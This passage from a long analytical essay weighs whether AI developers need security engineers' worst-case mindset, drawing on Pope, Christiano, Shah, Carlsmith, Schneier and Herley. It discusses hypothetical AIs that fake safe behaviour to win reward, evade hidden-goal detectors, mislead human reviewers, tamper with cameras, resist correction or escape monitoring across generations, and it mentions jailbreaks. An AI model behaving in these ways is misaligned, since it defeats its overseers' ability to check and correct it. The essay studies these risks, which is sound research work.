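The 2024 post argues that the conflict arises from training itself. Developers rely on assumptions, for example that their data teaches only good behaviour or that their tests would catch anything bad. They are also trying to build a superintelligence, which would learn better than any human. If one of the assumptions is false, such a system can discover this or something that follows from it. The developers would then wish the system were a weaker learner, because they want it to behave as if the assumption were true, while training pushes it towards behaviour that fits the facts. The post calls this an adversarial situation and concludes that the security mindset is useful. An earlier version, *Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?*, also says that nobody can break a true assumption, much as Coral said of a system with no bad states.

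A commenter objected that false assumptions do harm whether or not the system learns of them. A nuclear reactor or an aircraft's control system built on a false assumption can kill people without understanding anything. An intelligent system might also notice that an assumption will fail and do nothing, or even tell its operators. The post's author replied by narrowing the claim to assumptions about the learner itself, such as the assumption that a system trained to predict text won't learn to plan far ahead, but this doesn't fix the inference.

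The inference fails as it stands, because people can wish something were weaker without it being their adversary. If a car's brakes might fail, its owner would be safer with a weaker engine, because more power makes a crash worse, though the engine doesn't search for the fault in the brakes. A stronger learner is more likely to find a fault, but it does harm only if something leads it to use what it finds. If the planner is honest and the company has wrongly assumed that its power station has no design errors, the company should want a cleverer planner, which would spot the errors and report them.

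The post's example of a programming AI shows the missing condition. Its developers reward it for good code and penalize security holes. When it writes a program with a hole they can't detect, they give it the highest reward, which teaches it to write more such holes. The AI needed no hostile aim beforehand. The conflict arises because the reward favors exploiting the false assumption, and a more capable AI can produce subtler holes. With that condition added, the argument is sound, and it applies before anyone has built a misaligned AI, which is earlier than Pope's concession allows. But it is then very close to Yudkowsky's original claim about search and flawed checks. It also doesn't show that security engineers have the best methods for removing false assumptions, since spacecraft engineers remove them too, without assuming an adversary.

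### A method that works 99% of the time

Suppose a security filter stops 99% of new attacks. An attacker who tries 100 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 500 the chance exceeds 99%. Once a variation works, other attackers copy it. Pope concludes that such a filter will soon stop almost no attacks. The long effort to stop people from fooling image classifiers supports this conclusion. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini, quoted in Willison (2024), says that finding the flaws was essentially trivial, but that researchers had a very hard time devising defences that worked.

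Pope contrasts this with a training method that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time. He calls that very close to a full solution, because gradient descent won't adapt to defeat the method. He is right if developers train the same kind of system under the same conditions, since repeated use alone doesn't lower the success rate.

But developers won't keep the conditions the same, because they want each system to be more capable than the last. Matthew Gray, who comments as Vaniver, asked whether techniques that stop a chatbot from offending its users would also stop an AI biologist from accidentally killing patients. More worryingly, a capable system might behave well in training for the wrong reason. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers train it. Whatever its goals, Alex earns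 the most reward by always appearing safe while people are in control. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that most very capable systems would do this whatever their goals, so rewards could no longer shape those goals. The developers might then keep measuring 99% however far the true figure had fallen.

Pope considers this scenario very unlikely, partly because he thinks it relies on bad analogies with evolution and that a hidden schemer would have few ways to influence its own training. He asks whether anyone can imagine the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, only pretending to model what the eyes see. A commenter answered that other parts of the brain do something similar, for instance when people cling to stories about themselves that harm them. Pope replied that those parts affect what a person experiences next, and so what the person learns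 from, while a language model trained on a fixed body of text has much less of that influence. That was a good answer in 2023, but developers have since used far more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the comparison with the visual cortex is now less apt.

Even a reliable 99% may not be enough, since a reliability engineer wouldn't accept a 1% chance of losing a passenger aircraft, with or without an attacker. *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*, a reply to a later essay by Pope and Nora Belrose, argues that people who misjudge a dangerous AI may not survive to "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". Pope suggests raising the 99% by training several systems and having them check one another. But systems that share data and methods may fail together, as Knight and Leveson's programs did.

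### Copies and successors

Copies of a model all share the values its training produced. If the company trains one planner and runs 10,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that all of them have acceptable values and a 1% chance that none does, the same odds as for a single copy. In the bad case, there is no good copy to raise the alarm. If 100 companies each train a planner independently, the chance that all 100 turn out well is only 37%, but any bad one will probably be heavily outnumbered. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a single bad planner can do irreparable harm before the others stop it.

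(A planner that behaves well on 99% of its tasks is another matter. Ten thousand copies writing one plan each would produce about 100 bad plans. Pope's figure concerns the values that a training run produces, so this isn't an objection to him.)

When AI systems help to train their successors, the chance that every generation turns out well depends heavily on how the failure rate changes. If the rate stays at 1% per generation, that chance is 90% after ten generations and about half after 69. If the rate starts at 1% and each generation helps to halve the next one's, the chance never drops below 98%. If the rate instead doubles each time, because more capable systems are harder to check, the chance is below half after six generations. These rates are invented, and nobody knows which pattern is closest to the truth.

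Pope and Belrose argued in "AI is easy to control" that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, and that this can continue indefinitely. According to Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt accepted their argument on the condition that each generation gives the next one good values, and said that monitoring that only prevents a catastrophe wouldn't be enough. Greenblatt imagined that every AI smarter than humans was secretly waiting for tasks that people can't oversee. Monitoring might then work well for one generation but fail once AIs were given such tasks. Sam Marks agreed, and said he couldn't put the risk of such a breakdown below 1% without a concrete plan for getting from one generation to the next.

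Belrose, speaking for herself, answered that their case covers a wide range of AI designs, as long as developers can directly adjust the numbers inside the network. She added that developers can run many controlled experiments. Steven Byrnes had objected that experiments on an AI that keeps learning are open to question as soon as it learns something new, for example by reading the morning newspaper. Belrose replied that the experiments could include such learning. This would help, but an experiment can't easily include the knowledge and opportunities of an AI that nobody has built yet. Pope has treated the problem as real, working with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler on AIs that shape their own development or their successors', with the stated aim of making sure that "they don't go insane".

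### Breaking inputs, and who supplies them

Pope accepts that language models have real attackers once the public can use them. People write jailbreaks, messages designed to make a model break its developer's rules, and in 2023 a clever one could easily make ChatGPT do so. But the attacks came from users, and ChatGPT didn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would let it misbehave. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a defender of Pope and Belrose made the same point and added that a jailbreak is even an example of a human controlling the model.

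This is a fair account of jailbreaks, and a company that faces them needs security engineering against its users whatever it thinks of its model. But a jailbreaker searches for text that a model will mishandle, while the planner searches for text that a human reviewer will approve. A model with no tendency to jailbreak itself could still be very good at finding plans that people misjudge. How hard current systems search in this way has to be measured, and the behavior of ChatGPT in 2023 can't settle it.

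Pope also argues that good values don't have to withstand every possible input. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could probably make anyone act badly, but that doesn't mean everyone has bad values. He says the important question is whether a person or an AI moves towards such situations or away from them. People try to avoid being tortured into wrongdoing, and an AI that knew its weaknesses could likewise avoid inputs that exploit them. Pope thinks an AI that prefers to avoid such inputs is far easier to build than one that no input can corrupt.

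Pope tried the idea on GPT-4 with an invented hospital scenario in which it could switch off cameras to avoid harmful inputs. In about 20% of responses, it said it couldn't control the cameras. In the remaining responses, it chose to switch them off about half the time and almost always said it would alert staff or security. Pope had adjusted the scenario to get an answer, and GPT-4 was only describing what it would do, so the test shows that it understood the idea but not that it would act on it under pressure.

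Gray raised two difficulties. The first is that Pope's comparison assumes human values have turned out well enough. Gray doubts this, because some people seem to be on course to build an AI that kills everyone, themselves included. The second is that an AI that avoids anything liable to change its values may also resist its developers' attempts to correct it. This is a serious problem because retraining is designed to change a model's behaviour and may change its values too. An AI with the preference Pope describes would have to distinguish corruption of its values from correction, and if those values were slightly wrong, it might misjudge which was which. When Logan Riggs Smith proposed starting from a core of good values and having the AI avoid experiences that would erode it, Gray replied that this amounted to having "an alignment strategy at all". The hard part is finding that core and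 recognizing those experiences.

The preference also protects only the AI that holds it, and not the reviewer, unless the AI cares about the reviewer's judgement as well as its own and avoids plans that would mislead a person. Whether a planner looks for misleading plans at all depends on its design, as the researcher Alex Turner has argued.

### Raising children

Pope writes that the security mindset would be a terrible way to give children good values. He imagines a parenting book that promises to "Provably Ensure your Children Have Exactly the Goals You Intend". Most children turn out reasonably well without such proofs. Because children are the only example we have of general intelligences acquiring values, Pope is wary of using an approach for AI that suits them so badly.

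A commenter who lived with three small children suggested that Pope look into childproofing. Parents who lock the medicine cabinet consider what a curious child might do without treating the child as an enemy. This is a good example of the security mindset, although it protects the child's body rather than shaping the child's values. The commenter's nearest example for values was Direct Instruction, a teaching method that uses carefully chosen examples so that pupils infer the right rule and not a similar wrong one.

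Children also start with innate drives that an AI may lack. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Seth Herd cited sociopaths who had normal upbringings as evidence that these drives matter too. Another critic pointed out that a child is unlikely to be brilliant at getting rewards out of its parents. Pope could reply that AI developers have powers that parents lack, such as choosing everything a model reads and restarting its training from scratch. The comparison with children gives some reason to think that ordinary training can produce decent values, but it can't show how often that will happen in an AI more capable than its teachers.

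People also don't rely on upbringing alone once children grow up. One commenter argued that people refrain from stealing mostly because society enforces the rule, and that they often treat weaker outsiders, such as farm animals, much worse. That is probably too harsh, since most people would return a neighbour's wallet with nobody watching. But a bank that hires well-raised adults still counts the money in the tills and requires two signatures for a large transfer.

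## Positions in between: very low failure rates, and worst cases as a research method

Some researchers agree with Yudkowsky that a strong search finds the flaws in a check, but reject part of his conclusion. They disagree with him mostly about when a search becomes adversarial and what developers should do before then.

### A weak claim and a strong one

A commenter on the Arbital article about the AI safety mindset, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, separated a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim, which the commenter found intuitive and fairly easy to defend, is that designers should assume a maximizer may maximize very well. The strong claim is that whenever developers use gradient descent to do something impressive, they should assume it may produce a malicious superintelligence. The commenter called this considerably more speculative and thought the article never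 defended it.

The planner illustrates the difference. Suppose the company trains it to win approval, and it does so with plans that fool the reviewer. The company then regrets getting exactly what it trained for. Now suppose the training instead leaves the planner with a different goal, such as getting as much computing power as it can. It may write excellent plans for as long as doing so keeps it in use. The commenter expected most serious people to accept that both can happen, but not to accept that a planner with the wrong goal poses the same kind of problem as a codebreaker.

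Yudkowsky replied that he had only said the two fields are hard for some of the same reasons, and he gave two. First, a designer who rewards approval has to foresee every strange way of getting it, so the designer's search for tricks competes with the AI's. If the designer blocks one trick, the AI will probably settle on the nearest one that remains. Second, an AI with a different goal may pretend to have the intended one, so removing the differences the designer has noticed shows little about how many are left, just as fixing the known holes in a network doesn't make it secure.

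Yudkowsky also thought that training produces the wrong goal by default. His main evidence was human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced creatures who need technical training to understand that criterion. This is a real example of the strong claim, but only one, and natural selection had no developers watching it. He also mentioned programs that play Go. Training gives them a goal that is only related to winning, and after some work the engineers get it close enough that the programs win. He thought this worked because a game board is a small and tidy world, but it still shows that engineers can correct a default.

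The weak claim is reason enough not to have the planner search for whatever the reviewer rates highest. If only the weak claim holds, the company can still find out how often the reviewer was wrong by having experts spend weeks on a sample of approved plans. Distrusting that check as well requires the strong claim, since a planner with a hidden goal could submit honest plans until the experts stopped checking. Fear of catastrophe can rest on either claim, since a powerful planner that optimized only for approval could fail the Omni Test without any hidden goal.

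A later comment, apparently also Christiano's, divided the failures of existing safety proposals into two kinds. Some would rule a proposal out in practice, for example by making AI 100 times as expensive. Others look troubling mainly to someone with the security mindset. Researchers who work on one kind have less time for the other, and the commenter preferred to start with the first kind, then become stricter once it was clearer which approaches could work at all. A researcher can easily throw away an insecure first draft, so this plan is less open to Coral's objection that nobody can add security at the end, which she made about a company with a product to sell.

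### Making AI useful and making it secure

*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 blog post, argues for prioritizing security. It grew out of a discussion with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had argued that people build useful things by understanding how the parts work and putting them together deliberately, so a better understanding of AI makes AI more likely to do what people want.

The post's author replied that this isn't enough against much stronger optimizers, which can take over anything that nobody has secured. Most engineers never meet such optimizers, but AI researchers are trying to build them. Unlike a flawed bridge, which may fall down, a flawed AI might look for further weaknesses, hide them, and wait until it could bring down every bridge at once. The author thought Google had faced a milder version of this problem, since its engineers started out as experts in computer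 networks and had to become security experts because people kept gaming the search rankings.

The author also discussed a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that developers would have to be rather incompetent not to have some way of adding new terms to an AI's objective when it did something bad. The author accepted this as a fine answer when someone gives a system a bad input by accident, but considered it a poor answer to an intruder, who may already be inside and acting by the time anyone notices.

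The post uses a prison analogy to argue that transparency, the study of what goes on inside an AI, could miss harmful planning. Suppose prisoners do chores around the buildings, and the guards start watching office block 17. The guards can get more useful work done there by rewarding good work and punishing plotting, but prisoners who were planning a tunnel under block 17 will dig it under block 18 instead. Similarly, researchers can see every number in a neural network but understand only some of what the numbers do, so any harmful planning might take place in the parts they don't understand.

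The example assumes that the prisoners want to escape, so it relies on the strong claim again. If nobody is plotting, what the guards see in block 17 is a fair sample of the whole prison. Even if some prisoners are plotting, partial watching can help if they can't predict it. If a tunnel took 20 weeks to dig and guards searched a random tenth of the blocks each week, they would have an 88% chance of searching the right block at least once. So the argument is strongest when some part of the network stays permanently beyond anyone's understanding.

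### Failures that must be very rare

Shah replied in the comments that it would be better never to have a powerful opponent than to build defences against one. He listed several ways to avoid having one. Powerful AIs might turn out not to pursue explicit goals. People might become more capable alongside their AIs, so that no AI was ever far ahead of them. Researchers might work out how to align a slightly smarter system and then use it to design the next. Everyone might agree not to build the dangerous kind of AI. He also mentioned that quick fixes might be enough, but disliked this argument because nobody has said what counts as a quick fix.

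Shah still thought any such plan would need some of the caution used in security work. Suppose the company tests every new planner with a detector for hidden goals and uses only those that pass. Nothing is working against the detector at that stage. But if a bad planner gets through by chance, it can hide, resist correction and act as an attacker. He concluded that developers need very low rates of failure, "but in the absence of adversarial optimization".

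Suppose that one training run in 100 produces a hostile planner, and that the detector misses one hostile planner in 100 and never rejects a good one. About one in 10,000 of the planners that pass will be hostile. With the same detector, if 99 runs in 100 produced hostile planners, about half of those that passed would be hostile. On Shah's view, the company can improve its odds either by producing hostile planners less often or by missing fewer of them. The 1% miss rate would be almost meaningless if an attacker had designed a planner to fool this particular detector.

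(The company could also create that attacker by accident. If it adjusted the planner's training whenever the detector raised an alarm, gradient descent would strengthen whatever kept the detector quiet, including better concealment.)

Shah's reasoning requires much more than Pope's 99%, because one failure may be impossible to undo. He judges safety by failure rates, as a reliability engineer would, which Yudkowsky distrusts, but his standard is closer to a spacecraft engineer's.

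Its main weakness is that such low failure rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one training run in 10,000 produces a hostile planner, a company would have to train about 30,000 planners and find none hostile. Nobody can afford this with large models. The company could test the detector on many small planners that it had deliberately made hostile, but it would then have to argue that the large ones are similar. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with aircraft software, though there each unit of testing was an hour rather than a whole training run.

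Shah made all of this depend on gradual progress. He wrote that if he came to expect a sudden jump in ability, his beliefs would change radically and he would be much less optimistic. This makes sense because a detector that works on this year's planner is more likely to work on next year's if the two are similar. After a jump, the company's first failure would involve a system unlike any it had tested and far more able to exploit the mistake.

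In the same thread, a commenter explaining MIRI's view pointed out that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building an opponent, but thinks this is very hard and wants a safety method that would still work if an AI turned out much more capable than its developers intended. Shah agreed that such a method would be better, other things being equal, but expected it to take far more time, and nobody knows whether that time is available. This left a fairly narrow disagreement, mainly over how easily developers could build an opponent by mistake.

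Shah hoped that failures short of catastrophe would alert researchers to dangers they hadn't imagined. He also doubted that advanced AIs would ruthlessly pursue a simple goal, because a system that kept ignoring common sense would be useless long before it became dangerous. He thought an AI that was unsure of its goal would avoid extreme outcomes, since these are good for very few goals, and that it could easily work out that people don't want to die. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense, much as he expected. But an AI can know what people want without caring about it, so this supports his forecast about knowledge more than his forecast about behaviour.

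### The worst case as a research method

A researcher can also plan for the worst case without expecting it to happen. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described alternating between thinking of a plausible way to train a safe AI and thinking of a plausible story about how it would fail. He focuses on what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He rejects a method if he can find one plausible story of such a failure, even if he thinks it unlikely. He also rejects methods that would make an AI uncompetitive.

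His opening example is close to the planner and the reviewer. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for plans whose videos should be rated highly. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans involve gaining influence in ways that the AI can predict but no person would notice, then using it to tamper with the cameras. The cameras would then show a fiction that looks better than any real future, so the search picks one of those plans. Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain. He rejected the method because he could find nothing in the story that contradicts what he knows about the world.

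The next step is to repair the method and try to break it again. The company could give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, the AI learns facts about things off camera, such as what code a computer is running, through a process too complicated for the assistants to retrace. The assistants then couldn't warn the raters that the computer was about to tamper with the cameras.

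A third method restricts the AI to models of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined it failing because the AI simulated everything from atoms upwards. That is impossible, because no computer can simulate in atomic detail a world that includes the computer itself. A revised story, in which the AI reasons in concepts unfamiliar to people, still seemed possible. Imagining failures in this way is useful because a critic has to fill in the details, which sometimes show that the danger was impossible.

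Christiano admitted that planning for the worst case may be impossible, but it can also be easier than planning for a likely one. Researchers can invent a failure story faster than they can find out how a real system behaves, they can use very simple imaginary cases, and they don't have to know what future AI will look like. Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. If he failed, he expected to learn which situations make the problem hard. He also saw about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, and wanted experiments to go on in parallel.

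Christiano compared this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually turned them into exact definitions. A reader asked how his method compared with the security mindset and proposed a scale of what a developer might require before being satisfied with a method. The lowest standard is a story about how the method works. The next is that nobody can think of a plausible failure, and the one after that is that nobody can think of a physically possible one. The highest is an argument from concrete and very likely premises that the method won't fail. The reader took Christiano's standard to be plausible failures. Christiano answered that he saw little difference between plausible and physically possible failures, and no need for a firm line between them. He described the highest standard as a later stopping point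 in the same process, and expected experiments to replace theory as researchers went further.

Christiano and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what to expect. Christiano had called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure. Yudkowsky objected that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that newcomers would take the phrase to mean it happens only when someone adds unusual code. Christiano changed the wording but kept the idea. He wrote that it would also be strange if unzipping a file made a computer record everything its owner typed and send it to a stranger, and that well-written software should prevent this however compression works. Another reader noted that most possible bridges fall down, but the bridges people finish hardly ever do. Yudkowsky replied that this depends on someone knowing how to sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody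 knows how to do the equivalent for AI. His reply is a good reason to do Christiano's research, but it is less informative about how often an imperfect method will fail.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Because training would otherwise exploit any error in the estimate, the estimator has to be robust against an adversary. A company that followed this plan would aim for Shah's low failure rate, but would treat the estimator the way Yudkowsky would treat the reviewer.

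### Several reasons to assume the worst

People who assume the worst often have different reasons for doing so. Shlegeris (2021) separated these reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* after noticing that he had confused two of them himself. One reason is that something is optimizing against you. If a hostile AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers, the AI will probably find an action whose danger they miss. Shlegeris thinks that Yudkowsky is basically right about this case, and that it is not reassuring that only a tiny fraction of possible actions are disastrous.

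He had confused this reason with another, which is that most of the available options may be bad. Gradient descent isn't designed to produce a hostile AI, but if most of the AIs it could produce are hostile, it will probably produce one. If half the AIs that training might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half. Every reduction in the share of hostile AIs therefore makes people safer, because an AI that nobody ever trains can't do anything. But once a hostile AI exists, closing only some of the gaps in its developers' defences achieves little, because it will look for any that remain. This distinction supports Pope's view of training and Yudkowsky's view of what training may produce.

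Cryptography offers another reason to study worst cases. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening, because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. People who object that the assumption is unrealistic misunderstand its purpose. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that worst cases are often radically easier to think about than realistic ones.

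Researchers may also choose to work on the scenarios where they can do the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), so it helps about 25 times as much when p is 50% as when p is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore prepare for a world somewhat worse than expected, and someone as gloomy as Coral should prepare for a better one.

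The remaining reasons are more ordinary. A project may face 100 separate dangers, each as unlikely as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. If each independently had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 39%. People also tend to be too optimistic about their plans in general.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested reducing the list to two questions: when should people believe that things will go badly, and when should they work on cases where they do? A good answer to one can be a bad answer to the other. Christiano's camera story is a sound reason to look for a better training method, even if the story is unlikely. Anyone who cites it as evidence that AI will deceive its makers also has to show that it is likely.

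### Every option, or the options an AI will meet

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, finds a similar gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic and was speaking only for himself, thinks it plausible that current methods give AIs strange, inhuman motives. He also accepts that if an AI shaped the far future as hard as it could according to slightly wrong values, people would probably find the result worthless. But he says developers need only build an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, for instance by resisting shutdown or seizing power.

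Carlsmith divides the task into four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions where it has no real chance to go rogue. Second, they make sure it isn't faking compliance. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations, until they can justifiably predict what it will do where going rogue is possible. Fourth, they write instructions that forbid going rogue. This can succeed even if the AI has strange motives, provided it still follows instructions on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, or departs from them only in ways that aren't catastrophic. Showing that the AI would behave oddly on some possible input proves neither that it will meet that input nor that it would then seize power.

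Carlsmith draws a comparison with programs that recognize cats. Someone can construct images that fool such a program but wouldn't fool a person, so the program's idea of a cat is not quite the same as a person's. The program may still be reliable enough on ordinary photographs, including kinds it never saw in training. Asking it to find the most cat-like image possible would be a much harsher test. Carlsmith thinks that a motive such as honesty should work like the recognition task. An honest person rejects dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", might reject the same lies in every case that matters.

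This helps less when the AI is also searching hard for something else. Suppose the planner rejects every draft it considers a lie and submits the highest-rated of the rest. If misleading plans earn the best ratings, the winner may well mislead the reviewer without quite counting as a lie. The search can therefore exploit errors in the planner's concept of a lie even though the planner isn't maximizing honesty. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to his approach. The other is giving such rules the right weight, since an AI may override a weak rule when the stakes are high, and become useless if a rule is too strong. In a note to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he concedes that small errors in a concept are a real problem when the concept has to restrain some other optimization.

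The same difficulty affects the idea of preparing only for the inputs an AI will meet. Unlike a cat program, which doesn't choose its photographs, a planner generates its own drafts, and a stronger planner will consider stranger ones. The company therefore can't list the relevant cases without knowing how hard the planner searches. Carlsmith proposes limiting what the AI can do, so that there are fewer routes to close, and controlling when it becomes more capable. He would have developers increase an AI's ability only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and give it more freedom afterwards. That would avoid combining a new mind with new opportunities, the combination that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

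One reader thought Carlsmith was wrong to treat this as a question of how behaviour carries over to new situations. An AI that wanted only reward would behave well while its developers could control it and badly once it could escape, and neither would be surprising. Carlsmith's comparison with cat programs explicitly leaves out AIs that fake good behaviour, so it offers little reassurance about such an AI. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that have strange motives and are smarter than people to turn down power, and writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

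## The objection from within security: worst-case thinking has its own failures

Security engineers disagree about how far to assume the worst, so copying their approach wouldn't settle the question for AI developers. Schneier, whose essay on the security mindset Yudkowsky cites, has sharply criticized worst-case thinking. At a conference where expert panelists had described their nightmare scenarios, such as attacks on the power grid and the financial system, he said his own nightmare was that people would keep talking about nightmare scenarios.

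### Finding flaws and assuming disaster

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) describes such thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He makes four objections. People who think this way consider an action's risks but not its benefits, as when someone refuses to fly because planes can crash. They beg the question by requiring anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible. Their reasoning can support opposite policies, since planes that fly near volcanic ash may crash, but if they are grounded, donated organs may not reach patients in time. And it rewards ignorance, because people rely on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

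The volcano example also applies to AI. A superintelligence might kill everyone, and a ban on building one might leave people without a cure for the next plague, so imagining the worst doesn't settle whether to ban it. Yudkowsky's argument avoids this problem to the extent that it is about probability. He claims that a strong search makes a rare flaw likely to matter, and evidence can count for or against that. Schneier's objections apply fully to someone who only points out that the reviewer might one day approve a catastrophic plan.

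Schneier also thinks that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it. Building a superintelligence would be a very large change, so by his rule its developers would have to justify building it, though they wouldn't have to prove that every disaster is impossible.

Schneier's two essays are compatible, because looking for flaws is different from deciding what to do about them. He noticed that a stranger could have live ants sent to anyone, but he didn't call for a ban on ant farms. An engineer can likewise search hard for plans that would fool the reviewer, then ask how likely the planner is to write one and what it would take to prevent it. Schneier had already endorsed this kind of weighing in *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), where he said that a paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research "sounds like me". Herley had argued that people who ignore security advice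 are rational, because following it would take effort worth far more than the losses it would prevent.

### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley later made a more basic criticism, which Schneier (2016) recommended to his readers. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) shows that advice of the form "you are insecure unless you do X" cannot be refuted by observation. The advice implies that every secure system does X, so a critic would have to produce a secure system that doesn't. A break-in proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that one is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't prove the adviser wrong, since a thief might guess it tomorrow.

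One successful attack refutes the claim that a given set of precautions is enough. Precautions therefore accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but no event can justify dropping one. For example, experts tell people to use a different random password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to memorize 4,000 random bits, plus about 525 more to remember which password belongs to which account, which is equivalent to learning 1,362 digits of pi.

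Experts also have no good way to rank the precautions. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed greatly over which advice mattered most. In slides on the same subject, Herley recalls a 2009 dispute over whether websites should hide passwords as people type them. Schneier took a side and wrote a week later that he had probably been wrong.

An adviser might instead say only that a break-in *can* happen without X, but this is true of anything that X doesn't make impossible. The claim that X makes people *safer* is also hard to test. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, a researcher would have to watch millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution helped. Herley's partial remedy is to state the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible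 difference. If those conditions arise and no difference appears, the claim was wrong. The conditions have to be definite. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because someone defending the claim can always say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough.

Arbital's comparison of bridges and security uses the same asymmetry to argue for caution. Herley argues that it also protects bad advice from being refuted. Coral claims that people without the deeper security habit always fail to secure complex systems, and even fifteen years without an incident could not refute her. Nor could they refute a prediction that an AI built without the security mindset will eventually turn on its makers, if nobody says when or in what circumstances. Both claims may still be true, but the company could test a more definite one, such as that the reviewer will approve more harmful plans when the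 planner compares ten thousand drafts than when it compares ten.

Herley accepts that neglecting any defence may be an unacceptable risk for a very valuable target, and he doesn't conclude that people should drop every precaution they can't test. He also thinks waste matters less when a measure takes a lot of effort once and little afterwards, as a mathematical proof about a program usually does, than when it takes effort every day.

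### Why most weak systems escape attack

If attackers always found the weakest point, most internet users would be in constant trouble. Dinei Florêncio and Herley's 2011 workshop paper, "Where Do All the Attacks Go?", investigates why they aren't. It was reprinted in *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), which Schneier edited. Florêncio and Herley cite a survey in which 90% of people shared passwords between accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year.

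Their explanation is that an attack is a business, and most possible attacks would lose money. Suppose a thief tries one method on a large number of people. Person i falls for it with probability pᵢ and would then lose Gᵢ. The bank stops the theft with probability s, and the whole campaign costs C. The thief's expected profit is

(1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …) − C.

The thief can't tell beforehand who is careless, so the money from successful attacks has to cover the cost of all the failed ones. If too few people are careless in the same way, the attack would lose money, so the thief doesn't try it and even the careless aren't attacked.

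Florêncio and Herley give the example of a customer with $100 in a bank account whose password is her dog's name. Suppose 1% of customers choose such a password, and a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of them and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, a thief gets into one account for every million people attacked. But anyone can copy a method this simple. If 100 thieves use it, they all break into the same accounts and share the money, so each earns an average of $1 per million people. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs much more than that.

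This model is less reliable for predicting future attacks than for explaining past ones, because AI could greatly reduce the effort such research takes. It also leaves out attackers who want revenge or fame, those who value a target above its market price, and those who are after one particular person. Someone who wants a specific account will attack the victim's weakest point, because that offers the best chance of success for the resources spent. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) adds that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only when some victims are visibly worth much more than the rest. A reviewer who can authorize changes to a power station would be such a victim.

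The planner resembles the thief with a single target. It has one reviewer to satisfy, so a blind spot it finds once may work repeatedly, and it has no rivals to share the gains with. A discarded draft uses a little computing, which the company pays for. If the planner predicts the ratings itself, the reviewer never sees the failed drafts, so they give no warning. The economics that protect a careless bank customer therefore give the reviewer very little protection.

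Some of the model still applies. If experts examine approved plans and stop the bad ones in time, they reduce harm as a bank's fraud checks do, at least until the planner starts selecting for plans that get past the experts too. Florêncio and Herley also point out that thieves ignore an attack when an easier one pays as well. Researchers had found a way to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN, but thieves didn't need it because American cards without that protection also worked in Europe. Similarly, a planner with limited computing power may find a good plan with a top rating long before it finds a bad plan rated as highly. When each attempt takes little computing power, the reviewer's flaws are easier to find, but the planner will submit a harmful plan only if it scores at least as well as the honest plans already found.

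### Deciding what the attacker can do

Security engineers usually decide how much to assume by writing a threat model. A jeweller's might include a burglar with a drill and leave out an army. Engineers can then check whether a design meets the model, and if an attack the model left out succeeds, they learn that the model was too narrow. But Herley's problem remains, because nothing shows that a model was too broad. A successful attack will reveal the mistake if cryptographers wrongly assume that an attacker can't reverse a hash function, but no observation will correct them if they wrongly assume that the attacker can read the file of hashed passwords.

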